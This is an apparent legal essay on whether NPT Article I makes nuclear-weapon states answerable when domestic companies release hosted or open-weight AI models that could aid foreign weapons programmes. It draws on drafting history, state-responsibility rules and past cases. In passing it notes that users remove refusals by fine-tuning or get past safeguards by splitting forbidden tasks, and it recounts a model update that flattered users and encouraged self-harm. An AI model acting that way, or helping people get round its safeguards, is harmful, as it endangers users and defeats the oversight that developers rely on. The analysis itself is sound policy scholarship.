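# Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the release of capable AI models

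## What Article I promises and what releasing a model means

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states, which had the bomb before a fixed date, promise not to spread it, and all other parties promise elsewhere in the treaty not to acquire it.

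Companies in some of those five states offer AI models to users worldwide, and the models contain a great deal of knowledge about physics and engineering. If one of them gave real help to a foreign weapons programme, the company's home state might have broken Article I, depending on a few words in the treaty and on what the company does when it "releases" a model.

### The two clauses

In the official text, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Article I is a single sentence containing two promises. In the first, the transfer clause, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" a nuclear weapon, another nuclear explosive device, or control over either, "directly, or indirectly". In the second, the assistance clause, each state undertakes "not in any way to assist, encourage, or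 induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" the same things.

The transfer clause covers any recipient, including an ally, a terrorist group, a private firm or even another nuclear-weapon state, but it applies only to nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices and control over them. An AI model is none of these, so whether releasing one breaches Article I depends entirely on the assistance clause.

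The assistance clause in Article I covers any form of help, but only if the recipient is a state. A government that helped a terrorist group build a bomb would break other rules, but not this clause on its own. By contrast, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, forbids its parties to assist "anyone", as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* records. The limit in Article I matters here because much of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons concerns terrorists. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes a downloadable model as the perfect assistant for a "nonstate actor". It rightly cites Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw proliferation by non-state groups, as the source of the legal duty to stop such a person.

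### Who makes the promise, and who counts as a recipient

Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, Russia (as the successor of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in 1964. India first tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel cannot join as nuclear-weapon states because of the cut-off, as NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, explains in its guide to the treaty. North Korea joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Governments have disputed whether that withdrawal was valid, but North Korea is a non-nuclear-weapon state for the purposes of Article I either way, because it first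 tested after the cut-off.

So four states with nuclear arsenals count as non-nuclear-weapon states under this treaty. The assistance clause covers help to "any non-nuclear-weapon State". It omits the word "Party", which Article II uses for the states it binds, so a recipient need not have joined the treaty. An American laboratory that helped India build better warheads would be helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture nuclear weapons, whereas the same help to Britain would fall outside the clause. Article I places no duty on India, Pakistan or Israel themselves, because they never signed the treaty.

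Article I places no duty on companies, because only states are parties to the treaty and only they can breach it. International law's rules of attribution determine whether a company's conduct counts as its government's own act. Even when it does not, the government may have a duty of due diligence, meaning a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private persons under its jurisdiction, if a rule of international law requires it.

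In Article II, non-nuclear-weapon parties make the corresponding promise not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Article III requires those parties to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also forbids every party to supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the supply is subject to such inspections. Article IV preserves the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it.

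### How to read a treaty

The NPT has no court to rule on what Article I means, and the inspections under Article III check only the non-nuclear-weapon states. Governments have to interpret the text themselves, using the rules in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That convention is a year younger than the NPT and does not apply retroactively. But the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), a resolution with conclusions by the International Law Commission in its annex, treats both articles as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

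Reading begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, taken in good faith. "Assist" is a plain word, and "in any way" stretches it about as far as it will go. On the wording alone, handing over a useful document is assistance just as handing over a machine is. (The Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts have the same authority as the English one, so no argument should hang on a quirk of English.)

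Article I must also be read in context, which means the rest of the treaty, including its preamble, and any agreement the parties made when they concluded it. Article IV lists "scientific and technological information" among the things that states should exchange, while Article I does not mention information. A defender of free publication could argue that the drafters left it out on purpose. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Article I does not name any form of help. It also omits money, machine tools and training, and it would be strange to conclude that a nuclear-weapon state may supply all of those to a bomb programme.

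Article I also has to be read in light of the treaty's purpose, which supports both broad and narrow readings of "assist". The preamble's reference to "the prevention of wider dissemination of nuclear weapons" favours a broad reading. But the preamble also entitles all parties to share scientific information for peaceful atomic energy, and a reading that made every physics lecture suspect would defeat that aim.

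Under the Commission's conclusions, what parties do after signing a treaty also settles a term's meaning if it shows that they agree on that meaning. The conduct of private actors is not practice in this sense, so AI companies cannot loosen Article I by releasing models year after year. Governments might loosen it by allowing the releases, since the Commission holds that silence may amount to acceptance when "the circumstances call for some reaction". That condition is hard to meet when diplomats have scarcely discussed the subject. Pan and Cheng found in 2025 that multilateral talks on AI had dealt mostly with military uses, such as automated command and control of nuclear weapons. The treaty's age is not an obstacle in itself, since a term's meaning can develop over time if the parties intended it to.

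Drafting history ranks last, though more in weight than in order of use. Under Article 32, a reader may use the negotiating record to confirm a meaning already reached, or to determine the meaning when everything else leaves it unclear or produces an absurd result. The Commission calls interpretation "a single combined operation", and a reader need not wait until the text proves unclear to consult the record. But the International Court of Justice held that interpretation rests "above all upon the text", in a judgment on the border between Libya and Chad quoted in *May Preparatory Work be Used to Correct Rather than Confirm*.

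The rules of treaty interpretation can leave a term's meaning unsettled. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) applies them to an older dispute, over whether the United States "transfers" nuclear weapons by stationing them in five NATO countries that have none of their own. Stationing would be a breach under one dictionary sense of the word, moving a thing from one place to another, but not under another, handing over possession or control. The paper also considers the treaty's purpose, negotiating record and later practice, and finds that the rules can settle only one of four disputed practices. A nuclear-weapon state may not hand over control of its weapons in wartime, because the treaty still applies then. Governments have argued over "transfer" for more than half a century without settling it, so a dictionary will not settle what "assist" means for software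 that no negotiator could have seen.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer uses to turn a user's text into a reply. Releasing a model means giving people some degree of access to those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of release options, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to packages of weights, code and training data that anyone may download. The distinction that matters for Article I is between a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's servers, and an open-weight model, whose weights they can copy to their own machines.

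A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it, because every question and answer passes through the developer's computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor and cap usage, investigate abuse, cut off accounts, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can also ask customers who they are and use filters to block questions or answers. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy.

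*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. The company can stop distributing the model, but existing copies will go on working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional", meaning that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again. The company may publish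 a corrected version, but this helps only where users choose to install it.

Users can also switch off any filter that came with a model they have downloaded. They can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples they choose, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This leaves the developer with the choices it makes before release, such as how hard to test, whether to offer hosted access first, and what to leave out of the training data. Filtering the training data has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which it sharply reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and another in which a filter made no useful difference to gpt-oss.

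The difference between hosted and open-weight models is easy to overstate. A host can use its powers against misuse only if it detects the misuse, and users do get past safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The largest open-weight models take serious computing power and skill to run and adapt, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That offers some reassurance about lone criminals but very little under Article I, where the actor in question is a government.

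### What a model might supply

Whether a release helps anyone depends on what the model can produce. The most basic output is published facts, such as those in textbooks and encyclopedias. The next level is synthesis, in which the model gathers scattered public sources and puts them in an order that a non-specialist can follow. The highest level is step-by-step help with engineering problems, in which the user describes what went wrong and the model works out what to try next, as a hired consultant would. The usual measure is uplift, the extra ability a person or state gains beyond what existing sources already give. A fact from the library gives almost no uplift, but a good consultant may give a great deal, even if everything the consultant knows is in print somewhere.

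Early evidence concerned models' ability to find and combine public information. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, a 2023 model that later ones far surpass, found that a main source of risk was "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" (quoted in Pan and Cheng), because the model shortened the search. The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, are more concerned with engineering help. They argue that language models may come to substitute for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists seldom write down and that bomb programmes have always depended on.

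Allison and Herzog may be right, but their argument goes further than the evidence supports, as they partly acknowledge. They note how little systematic research exists on the subject, and they report a contrary view, that states have trouble absorbing new technology into nuclear programmes. Their simulation starts from index values they chose themselves, 50 for the world's ability to detect a secret programme and 20 for a state's ability to hide one. They offer it as an aid to thought, not a forecast, and it does not measure the uplift from any actual model. Advice also does not produce nuclear material, and producing that material has long been the hardest part of a weapons programme and the easiest to detect.

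American law has its own category for knowledge of this kind, called Restricted Data. The US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition, which follows the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Because the definition covers "all" such information, American practice treats it as "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The doctrine became famous through a 1979 court case over a magazine article.

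This is domestic law, and Article I does not mention secrecy. A state could in principle assist a bomb programme with unclassified material, or accidentally reveal a useless secret.

### Five questions

The assistance clause breaks down into questions that apply to any case. In an invented example, a government laboratory in a nuclear-weapon state emails a secret report on weapon design to the foreign ministry of a non-nuclear-weapon state that is quietly trying to build a bomb.

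| Question | Basis in Article I | The laboratory's email |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act was it? | The promise belongs to each "nuclear-weapon State" | The state's own, since the laboratory is part of the government |
| Was it help? | "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" | Yes, because the ministry could not have found the report elsewhere |
| Did it reach a non-nuclear-weapon state? | "any non-nuclear-weapon State" | Yes, because a ministry is part of its state |
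| Did it serve making or acquiring a weapon? | "manufacture or otherwise acquire" | Yes, because a programme exists and the report bears on it |
| What did the state know? | No express words | It knew the contents and chose the addressee |

This is about as clear a breach as one could construct, but small changes to the facts can weaken the case or remove the breach. If the attachment is a published textbook, it provides almost no help. The assistance clause applies if the ministry is Indian but not if it is French. A report on reactor safety would fall under Article IV. If the receiving country has no weapons programme and the ministry files the attachment unread, it is hard to argue that the sender assisted the country to manufacture weapons, because it is not trying to make any. "Encourage" and "induce" could still apply to a country that has yet to begin.

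Article I does not say whether a state that unknowingly assists another has broken its promise or has only been careless. A state can easily assist another by accident, though it can hardly encourage or induce one that way. If a laboratory clerk mistyped an address and sent documents to foreign engineers, the documents would help them as much as if the clerk had meant to send them.

A private company releasing a model differs from a state laboratory emailing a report to a foreign ministry. The company is not the state, it does not choose a particular recipient, and its model may or may not be able to write the report when asked. A company that hosts the model could at least search its logs for the ministry's questions, but if it publishes the weights, the company and its government may never find out that the ministry downloaded them.

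## What the drafters decided about information and private companies

An AI company that releases a model is a private body supplying information rather than machinery. The governments that negotiated the NPT had draft clauses on both information and private companies but included neither in the treaty, and their reasons matter here.

### The information clause

Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, traces the treaty to proposals that Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, first made at the United Nations in 1958. Mohamed Shaker was an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the later negotiations, so he was a well-placed witness but not a neutral one. Aiken's early proposals dealt with the weapons and control over them. The proposals first covered information in 1960, when Ireland, Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco asked the nuclear powers not to pass on "the information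 necessary for their manufacture". The General Assembly approved the text by 68 votes to none, but 26 countries, including the United States, abstained.

In public, the American delegation complained that the text called for promises of indefinite length that nobody could verify, and that it ignored the nuclear powers' own duty to stop building weapons. According to Shaker, the real reason was that the Eisenhower administration opposed any limit on sharing nuclear technology with its allies, and a ban on passing information threatened to impose one.

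The information clause survived anyway in what diplomats have since called the Irish resolution, which the Assembly adopted unanimously on 4 December 1961. The resolution called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not give control of their weapons to states without nuclear weapons, or transmit to those states the information needed to make them. The negotiators of the NPT did not copy this wording, which is why there is now a question about whether Article I covers knowledge.

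The drafters did not copy it. The drafts in Shaker's appendices differ considerably in what they would have forbidden nuclear states to do for others.

| Text | Help with making weapons | Preparations and testing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish resolution, December 1961 | No general clause | No | Information "necessary" for manufacture |
| US draft, August 1965 | Assistance in manufacture | No | No |
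| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Assistance in manufacture, with a separate article on support, encouragement and inducement | Both | Any information usable for making or using weapons |
| US amendments, March 1966 | Assistance, encouragement and inducement | Both | No |
| Identical US and Soviet drafts, August 1967, and the final treaty | "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" | No | No |

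The Soviet draft went furthest and would have barred nuclear states from sending others "any kind of manufacturing, research or other information or documentation" that could serve to make or use nuclear weapons. Six months later the Americans adopted the Soviet language on preparations and testing, but not the information clause. By August 1967 the drafters had removed the references to preparations, testing and information and added the phrase "in any way".

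### Left out, or covered by "in any way"?

One can read this history as a decision not to restrict information. Governments had written an information clause in 1961, and the Soviet Union had written a wider one in 1965, but the final text has none. The negotiators knew how to write such a clause, so they presumably chose to leave it out. The American government's explanation of the treaty to its allies supports this reading, since it began from the principle that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted".

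The recorded argument, however, was about a different kind of information. In 1966 the American delegate objected that the Soviet draft would keep allied armies from learning how to use nuclear weapons in battle, or even how to defend themselves against them. NATO's members had signed an agreement on sharing such atomic information only two years earlier, and according to Shaker, the Soviet draft would have ended it. Selezneva, in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, likewise explains the two articles as a compromise over NATO. Moscow wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons in any form, while Washington was bargaining with both Moscow and its own allies. Eventually the United States gave up its plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force, and the Soviet Union stopped insisting that existing NATO arrangements end.

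None of this shows a government asking for the freedom to tell a non-nuclear state how to build a bomb. The closest example is the American reluctance of 1960, but even then American law allowed the transfer of sensitive weapons information only to allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress was unwilling to extend such transfers much beyond Britain.

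There is also some direct evidence that the drafters meant general words to replace their lists. Britain's minister Fred Mulley told the negotiators in October 1967 that earlier drafts had been longer and more complicated, and that agreement had come through "finding simplified language". Canada's delegate quoted the remark with approval two days later, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (1967). Governments negotiated the treaty in this committee, which met in Geneva under joint American and Soviet chairmanship. If the drafters replaced a list with the words "in any way", they did not obviously make the rule narrower.

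The preamble supports the same reading. It places the treaty "in conformity with" General Assembly resolutions calling for an agreement to prevent the "wider dissemination of nuclear weapons". That phrase was the title of Ireland's agenda item, and the 1961 resolution is the one that called for such an agreement with every member's support. It would be odd to invoke that resolution while allowing something it was expressly meant to stop. Shaker reports that both superpowers regarded the treaty as faithful to the Irish resolution and free of loopholes.

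So the better view is that the treaty does not cover information on how to use nuclear weapons, but its assistance clause still covers information on how to make them. Under the Soviet draft, sending information that someone could use to make a weapon would have been a breach in itself. A government that mailed a good textbook on neutron physics to a foreign ministry might have broken the rule. The Irish test was narrower, because the information had to be necessary for making a weapon. Article I has neither test, and a breach depends on whether the information assisted a state in making or acquiring a weapon.

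The change matters a great deal for AI models because almost any capable model could produce some research information that a weapons programme might use. Under the Soviet wording, a government that supplied such a model to another state would have been open to an accusation of breach from the start. Under the final wording, an accuser has to show real help, so the model's measured uplift becomes part of the legal argument.

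The omission of "preparations" is harder to assess. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. She thought a ban on the last step alone would come very late, but a ban that covered politicians' first thoughts and scientists' laboratory research would be intrusive and very hard to apply. Shaker concludes from the final text that nuclear states may help with activities that do not amount to manufacture.

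That is reasonable for a reactor or a uranium mine. It is less convincing for weapon design, because a state that helps with the early design of a bomb has also helped with the bomb if the work continues. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate a more useful guide to what the ban on manufacture meant. Evidence that the purpose of an activity was to obtain a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach, and building a prototype, or parts with no other use, would count as manufacture. He did not regard enriching uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme as a violation in itself.

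Foster was discussing what non-nuclear states may do under Article II, and he said that no comprehensive definition was possible at the time. Still, "manufacture" presumably means the same thing in Articles I and II. On his approach, a model that helped engineers design a component with no use outside a bomb would be assisting manufacture, even if nobody had yet produced the nuclear material. Helping a government decide whether to start a programme would be much harder to bring within the clause, unless the help also encouraged or induced it to start.

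### Egypt's amendment on private companies

On 3 March 1966 the delegation of Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, warned the Geneva committee that the acts of persons, firms and semi-public bodies in the nuclear field could "afford a kind of loop-hole". It wanted the treaty to settle states' obligations to each other for the conduct of their nationals. It also raised the possibility of assistance through omission, negligence, carelessness or even accident.

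The identical drafts of August 1967 did not address this, so on 26 September Egypt proposed a new paragraph for Article I. It would have required each nuclear-weapon state to take "appropriate measures to ensure" that no person, company or other body under its jurisdiction, if engaged in nuclear activities, took part in an act that the article prohibited. Hussein Khallaf, the Egyptian delegate, defended the proposal at a meeting on 19 October, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1967). He argued that companies independent of the state played a great part in both conventional and nuclear armaments. He feared that governments would apply the treaty only to themselves, and he did not want its fate to depend on differences between national legal systems. He added that treaties of this kind often oblige their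 parties to take the measures needed to carry them out.

Nigeria proposed a similar duty in November, but for every party to the treaty, not just the nuclear-weapon states. It left this out of its next set of amendments.

Canada had answered Egypt a week before Khallaf's speech. Its delegate thought that Article I "implicitly" covered any practical problem with private bodies, and he was reluctant to reopen a text that the superpowers had struggled to agree on. Khallaf reasonably objected that Canada had not explained how the existing words covered these cases, even implicitly.

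The two superpowers answered in February 1968. Shaker reports that the Soviet delegation said Articles I and II were already broad and covered all possible recipients, including private individuals and associations. This was true of the transfer clause, but Egypt was worried about companies that give help, and prohibiting more kinds of recipients does not address that concern.

The American delegate did address the point, saying that American law obliged the government to "continue to be in control of work on nuclear weapons". He concluded that "it is the undertaking of governments with which we must be concerned". Egypt accepted these clarifications and did not press the matter. Shaker cites one dissenter, Professor Georges Fischer, who thought that both the Egyptian and the Nigerian texts should have gone into the treaty because the private sector's role in nuclear work was growing.

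### Why the American answer fits AI laboratories badly

The American answer was sensible in 1968, because a promise by the government was enough when the government controlled the work. The US government owned the weapons laboratories and the design secrets, and it controlled the nuclear material. A private firm could hardly have given a foreign programme serious help with weapon design without first obtaining something from the government.

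The government's promise is not linked to the work of a private AI laboratory. The laboratory trains a general model on an enormous amount of text, without setting out to work on nuclear weapons, and the model learns some things that are useful to a weapons programme. No official has to hand over a secret or direct the training. The government may have power to stop a release, as it showed in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, but that is much less than controlling the work. The born-secret doctrine doesn't give the government that control either, since a legal duty to keep a model's answer secret does not put the government in charge of the model.

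A lawyer for a worried non-nuclear state could argue that nobody in Geneva defended a right for private companies to help nuclear weapons programmes. Opponents of Egypt's amendment called it unnecessary because of facts that no longer hold. On this argument, governments should now use regulation to get the control they once had through owning the laboratories.

A lawyer for the company's home state could answer that the parties considered a clause on private companies and decided not to include it, so interpreters should not add it half a century later. This seems the stronger argument on the text, but it is awkward for the home state, which has to rely on a gap that the treaty's sponsors said did not exist.

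The American answer also covered only American law. France had left its seat on the committee empty and China was not a member, and neither joined the treaty until 1992. The Atomic Energy Act may have reassured Egypt about American companies in 1968, but Egypt had no similar assurance about French or Chinese ones.

Egypt's amendment might not have covered an AI company even if it had passed, because it applied only to bodies "engaged in nuclear activities". Reactor builders and uranium dealers fit that description. A software company whose general-purpose model can discuss nuclear physics probably does not, although one that trained a model specially for nuclear engineering might.

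### When a company's act becomes the state's act

Shaker did not think the amendment's failure left private companies outside the treaty. He writes that any violation by a person or body under a party's jurisdiction "would engage the international responsibility" of that party under well-established legal norms. If he is right, a private laboratory's release would count against its home state in the same way as a ministry's.

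He offers no case or rule in support, and as a general statement it is wrong. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001, a state answers for its own conduct, and private conduct counts as the state's only if a specific rule of attribution applies. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts have accepted the main attribution rules as customary law. States can also agree on a different rule, as they did in the Outer Space Treaty, which the same two superpowers had opened for signature in January 1967. Its parties accepted responsibility for national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The NPT has no such provision.

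The simplest rule, Article 4 of the Commission's articles, treats the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state. If a defence ministry or government research institute released a model, the release would automatically be an act of the state. A private developer is not an organ merely because it is large, strategically important or a government supplier. Even a state-owned company is normally legally separate from the state. To treat a private developer as an organ in fact, a court would have to find that it depended completely on the state and had no real autonomy, a test very few bodies have met.

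Article 4 does, however, always cover what officials themselves do. If officials gave a company secret weapons data that was then used to train a model, handing over the data would be an act of the state, whether or not the later release was. A formal decision to approve a release would also be an act of the state. The dispute would then be about whether officials had assisted a foreign programme by approving the release, and what they needed to know at the time, rather than about attribution.

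Under Article 5, a private body's conduct counts as the state's if the law has given it some governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. A private firm that runs a prison is the usual example. The contractors that operate America's weapons laboratories come much closer to meeting this test than any commercial AI developer. Selling subscriptions or publishing weights is ordinary business, so a model release would count as the state's conduct only if a law entrusted the developer with a public power, such as deciding which weapons information may become public, and the developer was exercising that power when it released the model.

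Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court refused to attribute their abuses to it because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States was still responsible for its own acts of support. By analogy, subsidies, contracts, shareholdings and a general policy in favour of open models would not make a release the state's act. The government would have to tell the company to release the model, or direct the release. A government that wanted its national models to spread abroad might well give such an instruction, but an accuser would have to prove it.

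Under Article 11, private conduct also counts as an act of the state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. But the continuing occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leader had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Praise alone is not enough, so a minister who congratulated a company on releasing a model would not have adopted the release on the state's behalf. The government would come much closer to adopting it if it declared the release to be its own policy and began to distribute the weights itself.

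These routes only determine whose act the release was. An accuser who proved that a government ordered a release would still have to show that the model helped a non-nuclear-weapon state towards a nuclear weapon.

### What due diligence could add

The more promising version of Shaker's claim is that a state is responsible for its own failure to restrain the company. The release then doesn't have to be attributed to the state, because the wrong is the government's inaction. The Tehran case is also an example of this, since Iran was responsible from the first day for failing to protect the embassy, even though the militants were not yet acting for it.

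But Iran had a duty to protect the embassy because two conventions on diplomatic and consular relations expressly imposed one. A duty of due diligence must come from a rule like that, and Article I contains no promise to prevent others from assisting.

The drafters already had a model for a promise of prevention. Shaker notes that "encourage" and "induce" came from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In that treaty the parties also undertake "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" such explosions at any place under their jurisdiction or control. The drafters took the words about encouragement but not those about prevention. Egypt's amendment would have added very similar words, but the superpowers rejected it. These facts make it hard to find a general duty of prevention in Article I.

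Other rules may require a state to restrain private companies. A state that ignored Resolution 1540 would breach the resolution, not Article I. The International Court of Justice held in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. One could argue that a government must therefore stop a company it knows is helping an NPT party break its promise not to build a bomb. The argument is weaker where the recipient is India, Pakistan or Israel, which never made that promise.

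A narrower argument remains under Article I, based on the words "in any way". A government might be assisting a programme if it knew the programme was drawing on a company's model, had the legal power to intervene, and deliberately let the help continue. Egypt had omissions like this in mind in 1966, and the wording is broad enough to include them. It is much harder to argue that carelessness counts, because a government that never noticed the programme has not obviously assisted anyone.

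Even on this argument, the government's responsibility would depend largely on how the company had released the model. If the company hosted the model, the government could order it to close the account and could fairly be blamed for refusing to do so. If the company had published the weights, the government could be faulted only for failing to act before the release, when it would seldom know which foreign programme, if any, would download them.

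## Accusations of breach since 1970 and what counts as assistance

No court or treaty body has ruled on whether a nuclear-weapon state broke the assistance clause. The closest substitutes for a ruling are a few cases in which governments suspected one another of a breach. The best documented concerns a shipment of magnets.

### Ring magnets for Pakistan

Between late 1994 and mid-1995 a Chinese company sent about 5,000 ring magnets, worth about $70,000, to the A. Q. Khan research laboratory in Pakistan, which enriched uranium for the country's weapons programme and was closed to international inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, such magnets were also used in stereo equipment and windscreen wipers, but these fitted the fast-spinning centrifuges Pakistan used for enrichment. A Hoover Institution account by the reporter who broke the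 story in February 1996 traces the magnets to an arm of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation.

American law required sanctions if the Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, determined that China had "willfully" exported sensitive nuclear weapons technology. Christopher concluded that a state-owned company had sold the magnets but that there was no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew. On 10 May 1996 the administration said it had no evidence that the Chinese government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme, as Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* recounts. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, then resumed considering loans for sales to China as normal.

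Reporters doubted Beijing's claim of ignorance. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), one asked how the claim could be credible in "such a tightly controlled society". McCurry, the president's spokesman, replied that Washington had no information to contradict it. He added that local bodies in China had a fair amount of autonomy and that central authorities might not normally regulate a $70,000 sale. At a later press conference, transcribed in USINFO's *Davis 11/5 Press Conference in Beijing*, a questioner objected that the seller was a state-run company controlled by a ministry.

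The finding was convenient for the administration. The Los Angeles Times called it an open secret that the administration did not want sanctions, because China would probably have retaliated against American firms. In return for avoiding sanctions, China promised not to assist any nuclear facility outside international inspection. It admitted nothing about the magnets. But the director of the American arms control agency later said, in USINFO's *ACDA Director Holum 10/9 Beijing Press Conference*, that China had confirmed the promise covered them.

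### The sanctions test and the treaty's test

The word "willfully" comes from American sanctions law and does not appear in Article I. The State Department distinguished between sanctions law and the treaty in written answers to senators, printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (1996). It said that a finding that a particular Chinese entity had sent the magnets would raise "legally distinct issues" from a finding that China had violated the NPT. The department said it had not determined that China had violated the treaty, but it did not say that China had complied. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* went further, saying that some of China's nuclear exports to Pakistan and Iran might have broken the treaty, American law or both.

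American law contains other tests for similar conduct, which differ on what the helper must know. A 1994 law (U.S. Code, 1995) imposes sanctions on a person who has "materially and with requisite knowledge contributed" to a foreign nuclear weapons effort. An older provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, cuts off American nuclear exports to any nation that has "assisted, encouraged, or induced" a non-nuclear-weapon state to engage in activities that involve nuclear material and have "direct significance" for making or acquiring an explosive device.

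This provision uses Article I's three verbs and does not require wilfulness or knowledge. But the cut-off applies only if the helper has also failed to make enough progress towards stopping, and the president may waive it. A government could therefore break the treaty without incurring any American sanction, and could also, at least in theory, be sanctioned without having broken it.

The five questions help clarify whether China breached Article I. The magnets helped Pakistan because they fitted its centrifuges, although American officials tacitly admitted that Pakistan could make its own magnets. Pakistan is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and the laboratory belonged to its government. Enrichment can be peaceful, but William Foster's assurance to the Senate on that point covered inspected civilian programmes, and the laboratory was neither inspected nor civilian. The disputed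 questions are whether the company's act counts as China's under the rules of attribution and what the Chinese government knew.

Chinese negotiators also argued that ring magnets were not on the "trigger list", which names the goods that suppliers may export only under inspection. The Americans accepted this, but replied that any help towards a bomb for a country without one went against the treaty's spirit. The magnets were also the main component of a type of bearing that did appear on control lists. Supplier governments wrote the trigger list to apply Article III, so China's argument was a decent answer to a charge under that article, but it did not answer a charge under Article I, which has no list. For the same reason, the absence of AI models from nuclear export lists would not settle whether releasing one counts as assistance.

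The case also shows that a government can more plausibly deny knowing about a small transaction. If officials can plausibly miss a state company's $70,000 sale to a foreign weapons laboratory, they can more easily miss a subscription to an AI model. That excuse weakens after a warning. Once the United States had complained about the magnets, China could hardly have claimed not to know about a second shipment.

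### Fuel for India and the problem of indirect help

The magnets were used directly in the machines. The American nuclear agreement with India raised a harder question, because its critics complained about uranium that India already had.

In July 2005 the United States and India announced a plan for civil nuclear trade, which had been largely closed to India since its 1974 nuclear test. India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to international inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinate their nuclear export rules, exempted India from its ban on supplying countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India could then import uranium for its inspected reactors while keeping other reactors for its weapons programme.

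To illustrate the objection, suppose a country mines 100 tonnes of uranium a year and uses 80 in its power stations, leaving 20 for making weapons material. If it imports 80 tonnes for the power stations, all 100 tonnes of its own uranium become available for weapons. Even if inspectors accounted for every gram of the imported fuel, the supply available to the weapons programme would have grown fivefold.

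The worry had some basis. India was struggling to mine enough uranium for its reactors when the two governments negotiated the deal. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam wrote in 2005 that India should classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and save domestic uranium for weapons.

Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who had advised on the agreement, answered in 2006 that India had enough uranium in the ground for a far larger arsenal than it wanted. He said that India was short of mining and milling capacity, which it could expand, and that weapons needed only a small part of the uranium that power stations used. If Tellis was right, the Indian government would have supplied the weapons programme first, with or without imports. In the example, the programme would still take 20 tonnes, and the imports would fuel power stations.

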